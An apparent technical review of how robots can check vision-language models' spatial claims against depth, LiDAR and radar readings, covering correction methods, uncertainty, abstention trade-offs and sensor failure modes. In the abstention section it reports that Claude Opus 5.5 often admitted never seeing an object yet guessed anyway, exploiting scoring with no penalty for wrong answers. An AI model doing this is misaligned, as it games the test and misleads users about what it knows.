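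This margin prevents the software from saying that one object is left or right of another when the two are nearly aligned, but its size in metres depends on how far away the objects are. In a picture 640 pixels wide, the margin is 51 pixels. With the example camera, that is 0.28 m for objects 3 m away and 0.56 m for objects 6 m away.

GPT-5.4 then rewrites the answer to fit the evidence. It is instructed to ignore the boxes for "in front of" and "behind", because flat boxes can't establish either relation. The software discards any correction that changes fewer than three characters or more than 50. The lower limit would have to be removed before the system could correct distances, since changing "3 m" to "4 m" alters only one character.

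The test of left and right used 60 yes-or-no questions, two for each of 30 pictures, and the correct answers to each pair were opposite. The VLM was LLaVA v1 13B, an old model that got one of the two questions right for every picture, so it must have given the same answer to both. Woodpecker, a correction method that uses only evidence about objects, raised the number of correct answers from 30 to 40. *RelCheck* raised it to 45.

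That gain of five is the difference between 13 questions that only RelCheck got right and eight that only Woodpecker got right, a split that could easily be due to chance. The full test of 240 questions, which also covered objects, counts and colours, provides better evidence. On that test, adding the scene graph and the boxes to the same language model produced a statistically significant gain (p = 0.025).

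In the eight lost cases, the boxes gave the right relation, but GPT-5.4 did not apply it because other evidence conflicted with it. An ordinary program that directly applied the left-right test result would have avoided these errors, but it would have repeated every mistake the detector made.

The detector introduced errors of its own. Asked whether an object was in the picture, LLaVA recognised 98.2% of the objects present, but only 79.6% after correction. Overall accuracy still rose, because LLaVA had answered "yes" far too often. With Woodpecker, the figure fell slightly further, to 79.2%, so the cause is probably the detector both methods share rather than the evidence about relations. This is a strong reason for a robot to treat "the detector found no step" as "cannot be measured" rather than "there is no step".

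### Asking the model about the opposite

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, check a yes-or-no answer without a detector. If a VLM says that the cup is left of the plate, the software also asks it whether the cup is right of the plate. For each question, it calculates

m = log p(yes) − log p(no)

from the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. The evidence for a "yes" is essentially m for the claim minus m for its opposite. As an invented example, a model might give "left" a probability of 80% and "right" a probability of 90%. The evidence is then 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, and the software would treat the answer as suspect, even though 80% looks confident on its own.

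The researchers had the software reject about 20% of answers. The table shows the percentage of the remaining false statements that the model had wrongly confirmed. The first figure is for rejecting the least confident answers, and the second is for RECAP.

| | VSR (everyday photographs) | What'sUp (controlled scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.8 → 14.8 | 23.6 → 19.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 94.6 → 80.2 | 82.8 → 70.4 |
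| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.5 → 54.6 | 75.8 → 58.0 |

RECAP helped in every case, but InternVL still confirmed 80% of the false statements about everyday photographs. InternVL answers "yes" to nearly everything, so rejecting a fifth of the answers isn't enough to make it reliable.

Because the same model answers both questions, it can be consistently wrong. If it has mistaken a bowl for the plate, it may correctly say that the cup is left of the bowl and deny that it is on the right, and the check will miss the error. RECAP also works only for relations with a clear opposite. It could test only 1,249 of the 2,195 statements in VSR, and the rest included all 225 statements about proximity, such as those using "near".

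Another way to test claims about left and right is to flip the picture horizontally, which turns a true "left of" into a false one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Look Again Before You Abstain*. If the model's confidence in the claim falls after the flip, the claim probably depended on the picture. Using this test raised the AUROC for distinguishing true and false claims from 0.57 to 0.77. Turning the picture upside down to test "above" and "below" gave an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, probably because the models have seen few upside-down rooms.

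### What these checks compare a claim with

None of these methods compares a claim with a reading from a ranging sensor.

| Method | Evidence | Distances in metres |
|---|---|---|
| *RelCheck* | Flat boxes, a scene graph and another VLM's answers | No |
| RECAP | The same VLM's answers about the opposite relation | No |
| Xu and colleagues | The same VLM's confidence with a mirrored picture | No |
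| Yang and colleagues | Flat boxes, and estimated depth for which object is nearer | No |

2D bounding boxes are enough to check left and right from the camera's viewpoint. They can't test "3 m away" because a single image doesn't determine scale, so RelCheck can check statements against sensor measurements only if a designer adds measured positions to its evidence. The paper suggests adding a network that estimates depth from the image, which would help with "in front of" and "behind", but those depths would still be estimates rather than measurements.

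Yang and colleagues' method comes closest to the three-way check described above. It labels a claim "inconclusive" if the detector is unsure, if two places in the picture match the object's name almost equally well, or if the estimated depths inside the object's outline vary too much. The same rules would work with a depth camera's readings.

Their labels agreed with human annotators' on about 95% of claims, but this figure overstates how well the checker works because most of the claims were true. On contradicted claims, which matter most, its F1 score was only 59%. F1 combines the share of false claims that the checker catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A checker can therefore have high overall accuracy and still miss many errors or raise many false alarms.

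Independent evidence seems to work better than asking a model to reconsider. When the researchers simply told three VLMs to revise their own reasoning, InternVL3.5-8B improved but the other two got worse. Corrections based on the checker's evidence improved all three on the same benchmark.

### When the reading is close to the limit

A sensor reading has an error too, so comparing it with a limit gives a probability. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a VLM says that a door handle is "within one metre". The depth camera reads 1.08 m, with a standard error of 0.05 m, which is the typical size of its random error. If the errors follow a bell curve and there is no strong prior information about the distance, the chance that the claim is true is

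Φ((1.00 − 1.08) / 0.05) = Φ(−1.6) ≈ 5%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table gives the same calculation for other invented readings and a less precise sensor.

| Reading | Standard error 0.05 m | Standard error 0.20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 m | 98% | 69% |
| 0.97 m | 73% | 56% |
| 1.08 m | 5% | 34% |

The designer has to decide how certain the software must be. If it requires 90% certainty either way, a reading of 1.08 m from the better sensor contradicts the claim, but the same reading from the worse sensor neither confirms nor contradicts it. With the worse sensor, the software should report "cannot be measured", even though it has a reading. A simple comparison of 1.08 with 1.00 would return "contradicted" for both sensors.

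The required certainty should depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. A robot that tells someone that a step down is more than a metre away needs stronger evidence than one that describes the furniture.

Claims about order, such as which object is nearer, work the same way, except that both readings contribute error. If a chair is measured at 3.00 m and a table at 3.05 m, each with a standard error of 0.05 m, the standard error of the difference is 0.07 m, and the chance that the chair is nearer is only 76%.

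Earlier knowledge can change the result. If a previous scan had put the door handle at 0.90 m with the same standard error, the best combined estimate would be 0.99 m, and the chance that the handle is within a metre would rise from 5% to 61%. This assumes that the door hasn't moved and that the two scans' errors are unrelated.

A standard error covers only random scatter. If the software has measured the wall instead of the handle, or the calibration is off, the true chance is not 5%, and averaging more readings won't correct the error.

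### Position estimates with realistic uncertainty

A robot may also hear about things it has not seen. *Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns a statement such as "I left my backpack on the table" into a probability for each part of a room. A language model first lists the tables on the robot's map and gives each a weight. For each table, a trained network then predicts where the backpack is likely to be and how uncertain that position is.

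The software divides the room into small cubes and adds two scores for each, one from the statement and one from the robot's colour and depth images. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so adding them multiplies the probabilities. For example, suppose the backpack is equally likely to be on either of two tables, and the robot looks at one table without finding it. If the robot would have spotted the backpack there 80% of the time, the chance that the backpack is on that table falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance that it is on the other table rises to 83%.

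This works only if the stated uncertainty is realistic. To test this, the researchers divided each error by its predicted standard deviation, squared the result and summed over the three dimensions. If the uncertainty is realistic, the sum should average 3. Their model averaged 1.8 in familiar scenes and 3.4 in unfamiliar ones, while a general language model that predicted the positions averaged 72 and 172. A few extreme misses inflate those last two averages, but 72 corresponds to errors about five times as large as the model predicted.

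This overconfidence then made the map less accurate. In 44 simulated runs where the robot's camera captured the object at some point, the new model placed an average of 22% of the probability on the right spot, compared with 13% for the best alternative. On a logarithmic measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, all three alternatives scored worse than ignoring the statement.

That result depends on the measure and on the runs. The alternatives still assigned far more probability to the correct location than the camera alone, which assigned it 0.6%. In ten other runs, where the camera never saw the object, all three also scored better than the camera alone on the logarithmic measure. An overconfident statement can therefore be better than none when the robot has little other information.

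Naveen and colleagues also ran the system on a Spot robot, but only three times. They tested descriptions given to the robot, not answers written by a VLM. A VLM's claims could be added to a map in the same way, but someone would first have to measure how far off they usually are.

### What it costs to decline

A system should decline often enough to avoid giving people wrong answers, but not so often that it becomes useless. ActSpace-Bench, the test in which models explore scanned rooms, measures both kinds of failure. The main results of Liu and colleagues cover 899 questions that have answers and 63 that don't, because the researchers had removed the photographs of the object in question. The table gives percentages, and the score on answerable questions counts only those the model tried.

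| | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Score on answerable questions tried | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.8 | 1.6 | 83.9 | 82.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 | 4.7 | 67.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3 | 12.6 | 81.5 | 68.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 44.4 | 27.6 | 55.3 | 40.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50.3 | 20.8 | 56.7 | 45.2 |
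| GPT-6.1 Terra | 84.1 | 39.2 | 87.1 | 55.1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 declined none of the unanswerable questions. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84.1% of them, but it also declined 39.2% of the answerable questions, about 350 in all. The people declined about the same share of the unanswerable questions as Terra and almost none of the answerable ones, but they had received the right photographs and saw only 11 unanswerable questions.

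Many of Terra's refusals were reasonable given the evidence it still had. It declined 71% of the questions whose evidence it had seen but no longer had, and scored 89% on the ones it answered. A better memory would therefore probably reduce its refusals more than an instruction to answer more often.

In 37.4% of runs, Opus's output stated that it had never seen an object, then gave a guess anyway. The scoring encourages this because declining an answerable question gets no points and a wrong answer carries no penalty.

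A large enough penalty for wrong answers would change which model ranks first. If partial credit counts as a fraction of a correct answer, the published rates imply that Opus would still lead with a penalty of half a point per wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol would lead with a one-point penalty, and Terra would lead with a two-point penalty, scoring about 370 points to Sol's 290 and Opus's 210. The overall score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for a robot whose wrong answers can hurt someone.

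Scores also depend on the share of unanswerable questions, which is under 7% in these results but may be far higher among the questions people ask. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), 50 people watched first-person videos of indoor scenes and wrote questions for a robot. The researchers reviewed 500 questions and found about 32% too ambiguous to answer. If the unanswerable share in ActSpace-Bench were that high and the models' rates stayed the same, Terra would score about 63 and Opus about 54, even with no penalty for wrong answers.

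Strict limits on errors can make a system decline most of the time. Xu and colleagues tested claims about which objects were in a picture, using the older model LLaVA-1.5. To keep false claims below 5% of the claims it presented, the system had to withhold 82% of all claims.

They therefore let the system look again at enlarged parts of the picture. With a guaranteed limit of 10% false claims, this raised the share of claims the system could make from 23% to 32%. With a limit of 5%, it didn't help. The software also had to set a new threshold for claims it had looked at again, because a closer look also raises the model's confidence in some false claims. With the old threshold, the system exceeded its error limit in all 300 trials.

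A robot has more ways to look again, since it can take another depth reading or move. It can also give the part of the answer it has measured. For the chair in the example, it could say, "The chair is 3.1 m from me, and I can't see behind it", and then drive round to check whether anyone is there.

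## When does the measurement itself mislead?

A robot can report a distance to the centimetre from a working sensor and still be wrong by metres, because errors can enter at any stage between the sensor and the sentence. In this invented example, a robot answers a question about a chair that was 3.00 m away when the robot took the reading. It uses the stereo camera described earlier, with a focal length of 552 pixels and a baseline of 5 cm.

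| Stage | What goes wrong | Robot's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The camera matches the two images with an error of 0.08 pixels | 3.03 m | 3.00 m |
| Calibration | The lenses have shifted, which makes every disparity half a pixel too small | 3.17 m | 3.00 m |
| Timing | The robot drives towards the chair at 0.5 m/s for the 4.1 seconds the VLM takes to answer | 3.00 m | 0.95 m |
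| Object | The chair's mask mostly covers the wall behind it | 5.00 m | 3.00 m |
| Wording | The listener wants the gap in front of the bumper, which is 0.40 m ahead of the camera | 3.00 m | 2.60 m |

All five answers look equally precise. Random error in the reading is the easiest to calculate, and here it is the smallest.

### Why stereo error grows with distance

A stereo camera calculates depth as Z = fB / d, so a small error in the disparity d becomes an error in depth. Rossi, Cioccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Outdoor Characterization and Geometry-Aware Error Modelling of an RGB-D Stereo Camera*, derive its size. The slope of the formula is fB / d², ignoring the sign, so a disparity error Δd changes the depth by about fB Δd / d². Replacing d with fB / Z gives

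ΔZ ≈ Z² Δd / (fB)

Doubling the distance quadruples the uncertainty. An object twice as far away shifts half as much between the two images, so the same matching error causes twice the percentage error in distance, and that percentage applies to a distance twice as long.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding VLN*, tested how much this matters for a robot that follows route instructions. Their VLM picks a point in the picture, and the software uses the depth there to work out where to drive. They simulated the noise of a RealSense D435 camera with a focal length of 277.13 pixels, a baseline of 0.05 m and a typical disparity error of 0.08 pixels. The formula gives

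- at 2 m: 2² × 0.08 / (277.13 × 0.05) = 0.023 m
- at 4 m: 4² × 0.08 / (277.13 × 0.05) = 0.092 m

With this noise, the success rate in simulated runs fell from 69.9% to 65.5%, and the robot's average final distance from the goal rose from 3.66 m to 4.14 m.

A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 3 m of the goal, and depth errors of a few centimetres can't directly make a robot miss that limit. The noise probably lowered the success rate indirectly, because the system also uses depth to track the camera's position and map obstacles. The simulation also deleted any reading that the noise pushed beyond 5 m, so missing readings may explain part of the drop.

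The simulated noise was random and centred on the true disparity, while a real camera's readings can also be consistently too high or too low. Rossi and colleagues measured this bias in a RealSense D455 on a farm. They placed a one-square-metre panel 4 to 16 m away, up to 35 degrees from the centre of the view, and ran 128 tests at noon and around sunset. They then fitted a formula that predicts the bias from distance and angle. After they used it to correct the readings, the average error was still 0.40 to 0.51 m, depending on the conditions. Each version of the formula has six adjustable weights fitted to at most 32 measurements, so the error at a new site would probably be larger.

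Averaging many frames reduces random noise but not bias. Doubling the baseline halves the uncertainty caused by a given matching error. But it also increases the shortest distance the camera can measure, because nearby objects shift too far between the two images for the camera to match them.

Noise can also make obstacles appear on a robot's map that don't exist. In simulated trials of the system that keeps robots away from hazards such as wet floors, Ravichandran and colleagues found that these "ghost obstacles", caused by depth noise, blocked safe routes. On a real Spot robot, the depth camera's readings were so noisy and sparse that the researchers instead used a neural network's depth estimates, scaled to fit the readings.

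### Missing readings and false ones

Difficult surfaces cause missing readings and false ones. When a reading is missing, the sensor returns zero or nothing, so software can detect the gap and report no distance. A false reading looks ordinary but is the distance to something else.

Glass can cause both missing and incorrect depth readings. A depth camera pointed at a glass door 2 m away may return nothing, or 5 m, the distance to the wall behind the door. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation*, recorded a campus lobby with an iPhone 17 Pro and built a map from the raw depth readings. A path planner using this map plotted a route for the robot straight through the glass doors.

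The remedy combines the readings with the network Depth Anything 3, which estimates the shape of the scene but not its scale. The software calculates many pairs of scale and offset, each from a small patch of the image, and keeps the pair that best fits the readings across the whole image. If most readings are correct, they determine which pair is kept, despite the false readings from the glass. With the corrected map, the planner avoided the doors.

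This method had an average relative error of 17.2% on 316 pictures in which glass had caused large sensor errors, compared with 32.3% when the software fitted all the readings at once. That may be enough to mark a glass door as an obstacle, but it is too imprecise to give the door's distance to the centimetre.

On the other 601 pictures, the method's error was 5.5%, while the raw readings were off by at most 3%. This comparison favours the sensor, because the reference depth outside the glass came from the same sensor, but it still suggests applying the correction only where there is glass. The method fails when false readings fill most of the picture, or when the network estimates the depth of the background instead of the glass.

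Small transparent objects cause the same problem for a robot arm. *MIR-Depth* (2026) compares programs that repair depth images of such objects. Two programs that treated every nonzero reading as correct spread the background's depth across the object, with average errors of about 38 mm. The paper's own method filled in 92% of the missing pixels to within 20 mm of the reference depth. Where the camera had returned a reading, the method reduced the error at only 65% of pixels. The two percentages measure different things, but the second shows how hard it is to correct false readings without disturbing good ones.

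### Mirrors

A structured-light camera pointed at a mirror returns either no signal or unreliable depth, according to *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026). Other sensors may measure the length of the light's path via the mirror to the reflected object. If a robot is 2 m from a mirror and a chair stands 1 m in front of the mirror, the reading for the chair's reflection is about 3 m. The robot would then place a chair 1 m behind the glass, where there may be only a wall.

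Yin, Guo and colleagues (*When Depth Lies*, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can cope with misleading depth readings. They collected 1,011 pictures containing mirrors, glass and other reflective surfaces, each with a depth map. One set of questions asked whether moving in a given direction would risk a collision. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B answered 52.6% of these correctly from the picture alone and 36.0% when the depth map was added, not much better than random guessing (33.3%). The percentages are consistent with a set of 175 questions, which would mean about 29 fewer correct answers with the depth map.

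As a control, the researchers gave four models 10,000 questions about scenes without reflections. Adding depth changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the presence of a second image probably didn't cause the fall. However, the control isn't an exact match because it had no collision questions. The harm was concentrated in those questions, since the model's overall accuracy in the reflective scenes barely changed (30.3% without depth and 29.6% with it).

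Marking the outline of each reflective surface on both images raised the collision score only from 36.0% to 38.3%. Having ordinary software delete the depth readings inside the outline before the model receives them would be safer, since false readings would become missing ones. But human annotators drew these outlines, and a robot would need a detector that finds mirrors reliably.

### Dark, shiny and thin objects

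Dark surfaces reflect little light, so their echoes are weak. *A Six-Tap 720 × 488-Pixel Short-Pulse Indirect Time-of-Flight Image Sensor* reports measurements from a sensor with a range of 100 m under light as strong as direct sunlight. The noise was 0.1% of the full range (about 10 cm) for a target that reflected 80% of the light and 0.9% (about 90 cm) for one that reflected 10%. Sunlight makes the noise worse because the sensor has to separate the sun's infrared light from its own.

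Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, placed difficult objects in front of a low-cost LiDAR intended for a remotely driven wheelchair. With no test object, 86% of beams in the forward 60 degrees returned a distance. That fell to 76% with a matte plastic box, 65% with a translucent bottle and 55% with crinkled foil. A thin film over the sensor's window also reduced the share, to 59% on average over several objects.

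These figures include readings whether or not the distances were correct. A beam that passed through the bottle and hit the wall behind it also counted as a valid return. An obstacle alarm that required three returns within 1.10 m went off in all 1,878 scans with a test object, but also in all 147 scans without one, because walls and furniture were within range. Chandra and colleagues therefore do not claim that the LiDAR detected the objects.

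A LiDAR can miss thin objects without leaving a gap in the data. This LiDAR takes 3,000 measurements a second and turns about 10.8 times a second, so its beams are about 1.3 degrees apart, or 6.8 cm at a distance of 3 m. If the beams are much narrower than that, a chair leg 3 cm wide falls between them in more than half of all positions, and every beam returns a correct distance to the wall behind. Combining scans as the robot moves makes a beam more likely to hit the leg, but only if the robot's record of its own movement is accurate.

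### Fog, smoke and rain

Fog weakens a LiDAR pulse on the way to an object and again on the way back. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving data, uses the standard formula, in which the strength of the echo is proportional to

exp(−2αR)

where R is the range and α describes the density of the fog. With α = 0.05 per metre, an object 10 m away returns 37% of the echo it would return in clear air, and an object 20 m away returns 14%. The fog also scatters light back to the sensor. When this scattered light is stronger than the object's echo, the simulation replaces the object's point with a false one nearer the sensor.

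*Fog-FWL* (2026) measured how much fog weakens LiDAR echoes, using machine-generated fog between the sensor and parked vehicles. Parts of the vehicles tended to disappear from the scans when the average echo fell below 40% of its strength in clear air. This limit would differ for other sensors.

The pattern of false points determines how easily software can remove them. Rain and snow scatter them at random, so a filter can delete points that have no close neighbours. According to *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy*, dense fog, dust and fine spray often produce a "wall" of points at the edge of the cloud instead. A filter for isolated points would not remove this wall, so a robot might report an obstacle 2 m ahead where there is only mist.

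In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) looked for weather limits beyond which a sensor should be ignored, such as a maximum rainfall rate for LiDAR. They used an outdoor site that ran from January 2022 to March 2024, with targets up to 250 m away and weather instruments across the site. Sensor performance was related to rainfall and visibility in several cases, but water on the sensor windows and targets also affected the readings, and the uncertainties were too large to set a clear limit. A robot therefore needs to monitor its own readings as well as the weather.

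### Calibration that drifts

A calibration that was correct in the workshop can be wrong a month later. *Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* lists vibration and temperature changes among the causes. If a LiDAR turns by one degree relative to the example camera, its points land about 10 pixels from their correct positions in the image. At 10 m, that is an error of 17 cm, which hardly matters for an object as wide as a car, but the robot could assign a narrow signpost the distance of the building behind it.

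A shift inside a stereo camera changes the distances it measures. With the half-pixel fault in the table, an object at 1 m reads 1.02 m, while one at 6 m reads 6.73 m. The usual remedy is to measure a target at a known distance, which should be about as far away as the objects the robot will describe. A check at 1 m would show an error of only 2 cm, which is easy to dismiss as noise, and would miss the 73 cm error at 6 m.

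### Delay between the sensors and the sentence

A picture and a LiDAR scan rarely come from the same moment. On the wheelchair platform, reading the camera took 48 milliseconds on average and reading the LiDAR took 90, so two results that software treats as simultaneous could describe moments about 42 milliseconds apart. A robot driving at 0.5 m/s moves only 2 cm in that time. But one turning at 90 degrees per second rotates by 3.8 degrees, which shifts an object 3 m away by 20 cm, or about 36 pixels in the example camera. The software is therefore much more likely to attach a reading to the wrong object when the robot is turning than when it is driving straight.

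Software can reduce this error by recording the time of each reading and correcting for the robot's movement in between. This requires accurate clocks and motion sensors, and it doesn't correct for the movement of other things. Edge-BehAV stops the robot before measuring, which avoids error from the robot's own movement but not from other things moving.

The VLM's delay is usually much longer. In the tests by Ravichandran and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 27B took an average of 4.1 seconds to respond and Qwen3-VL 30B took 26.6. In the table's example, the robot travels 2.05 m before the answer is ready. The software can subtract that distance before it fills in the number.

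That correction works for a chair but not for a person. Someone who was 3 m away and walking towards the robot at 1 m/s would have reached it before the sentence was finished. For anything that can move, the software should take a new reading when the sentence is ready.

### A correct reading on the wrong object

When a mask covers more wall than chair, the median is the distance to the wall. The readings from a flat wall agree closely, so a check on their spread may pass. A better check looks for two groups of distances inside the mask. If 40% of the readings are near 3 m and 60% are near 5 m, the software can report that the distance is uncertain, or try again with a tighter outline. This check fails when the chair stands against the wall, because the two groups merge. It also fails when the mask misses the chair entirely, because there is only one group. In either case, as with the bad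 masks in SpaceMCP, the software doesn't mark the result as doubtful.

It is harder to catch the software measuring the wrong one of two chairs. If one chair is at 2.1 m and the other at 3.4 m, both readings are correct, and a second depth sensor would confirm whichever one the software selected. The robot has to identify the object it measured, for example by saying "the red chair by the window is 3.4 m away" or by marking it in a picture, as the dice-handling arm does. The description is useful only if the VLM describes the chair that the software measured, and someone has to look at the picture for the mark to help.

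When the camera moves, the software also has to recognise the same chair from a new angle. To prepare their training data, Li and colleagues stored a 3D position for each object and accepted a new position only if it was within 2 m of the last valid one. This rule prevents the label from jumping to a chair across the room, but the label could still jump between two chairs 1 m apart. When they trained the model without this matching across views, its success rate fell from 69.9% to 62.2%. Depth noise caused a smaller drop, but the two tests aren't directly comparable because one changed the training data and the other changed the sensor readings.

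Ravichandran and colleagues reported success in 86.6% of 30 trials on the real Spot robot. One failure occurred because the VLM chose a rule that was too strict. The others came from putting a hazard in the wrong place or misidentifying an object, and a better VLM might not have prevented them.

### Maps that are out of date

A position stored in a map becomes wrong when the object moves. If someone pushes a chair from 3.00 m away to 1.50 m away, the software still uses the old coordinates and calculates 3.00 m.

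The robot can test a map entry by looking at the stored place again. If the map has a chair at 3.00 m in some direction and the depth camera now measures 5.00 m in that direction, the chair has probably gone. This check doesn't reveal where the chair went, and it can't show whether the chair is still there if something nearer blocks the view. It can also lead the robot to delete the entry for a real object, such as a glass table, if the camera measures the background through it.

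A stored position can also be out of date. In the training data for GroundingVLN, the software kept an object's last valid position for up to five decision points after losing track of it. This preserves the position of a sofa when the robot turns away, but five decision points would be too long for a person or a dog, who might have moved. A map could store a time limit for each kind of object, and the robot could include the measurement's age in its answer: "The chair was 3 m from here ten minutes ago."

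An error in the robot's estimate of its own position makes every stored distance wrong, even if nothing in the room has moved. Dense smoke can cause such an error.

### Using radar when LiDAR fails

Radar is much less sensitive to smoke and fog. FogDrive explains that a car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, while fog droplets are only 0.001 to 0.04 mm across, so the waves pass them with little loss. Radar usually gives much less spatial detail than LiDAR, so it is more useful as a check or a backup than as a replacement.

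In *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) drove a ground robot through tunnels filled with artificial smoke. This smoke affected the sensor, unlike the virtual smoke in the Austrian study. In one run, the LiDAR kept returning scans, but they were so corrupted that the position calculated from them ended up kilometres from the radar-based one. In the other run, the LiDAR stopped sending scans and the calculated position froze.

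The system checks the LiDAR in two ways. A timer rejects the LiDAR if its latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old. A neural network is trained on 12 measures of the LiDAR's behaviour in clear air, such as the number of points and the disagreement with radar. When the measures no longer fit the normal pattern, the system switches to radar.

In the run with corrupted scans, the network triggered the switch after 78 seconds, while the timer would not have triggered it until 130 seconds. A timer detects missing readings, but here it would have left the robot relying on false ones for almost a minute. The 1.5-second limit is also too long for stating distances, since a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 0.75 m in that time.

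Changes in the LiDAR's own data were a more useful warning here than its disagreement with radar. Removing the radar comparison delayed the switch by only 0.3 seconds, while removing the measures of the number and spread of LiDAR points delayed it by 47 seconds.

After the switch, the system's position estimate differed from the radar-based one by about 1.1 m. The tunnels had no independent position measurements, so this shows agreement with radar, not accuracy. The researchers tested only two runs with smoke, and they trained the network on a clear-air run along one of the same routes.

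The review *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) describes a system that detects LiDAR failure by checking how well the LiDAR and radar data overlap. The system's test simulated smoke by deleting LiDAR scans, so it covered missing readings but not the false points that real smoke can produce.

### Deliberate interference

People can also cause false readings on purpose. In experiments, security researchers have aimed light at a LiDAR to add false points or hide real ones, which gives the robot a wrong distance. They have also used printed patterns to make an object detector miss or mislabel objects, which can attach a correct distance to the wrong name.

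Comparing independent sensors is an obvious defence against deliberate interference, because an attacker would have to mislead several of them consistently. The tunnel results support this only indirectly. Smoke changes the number and spread of LiDAR points in ways a monitor can learn to recognise, but an attacker may try to keep the data looking normal. A test with smoke therefore can't show how well the same monitor would detect an attack.

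### When sensors agree or disagree

Agreement between sensors is useful evidence only if they fail for different reasons. Two depth cameras can both miss a glass door and give the same distance to the wall behind it. An ultrasonic sensor can detect the glass because it uses sound. However, Zheng and colleagues note that such sensors add cost and often provide too little detail or work too slowly for navigation.

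When two sensors disagree, the software needs a rule for what to do. Using the shorter distance is safer for avoiding collisions, but the robot would then stop for fog that registers as a wall. Chandra and colleagues designed their wheelchair so that its sensors can stop it but not start or steer it. A false obstacle therefore causes a delay rather than a crash. A missed obstacle is still dangerous, though, and the researchers have not yet tested the complete safety system.

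When its sensors disagree, the robot can say so in a spoken answer or report only what they agree on. If the LiDAR measures 2 m and the radar measures 5 m, "something may be 2 m ahead" is more accurate than reporting the average of 3.5 m, because neither sensor detected anything at that distance.

### Wording the answer

A correct reading can still lead to a false statement. The wheelchair's LiDAR scans a single horizontal slice, so it can't detect a step down below that slice or a shelf above it. If all its forward readings are longer than 2 m, "my scanner detects nothing within 2 m at its own height" is accurate, but "the way ahead is clear for 2 m" may be false because it also covers space the scanner didn't measure.

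A distance given with too many digits can also mislead. At 4 m, the noise in the GroundingVLN test has a standard deviation of 9 cm, so about one reading in twenty is off by more than 18 cm. "About 4 m" is a better answer than "3.97 m", which implies far more precision than the readings have. If the listener needs to avoid a collision, "at least 3.8 m" is more useful, provided the software has measured the right object and the reading is still current.
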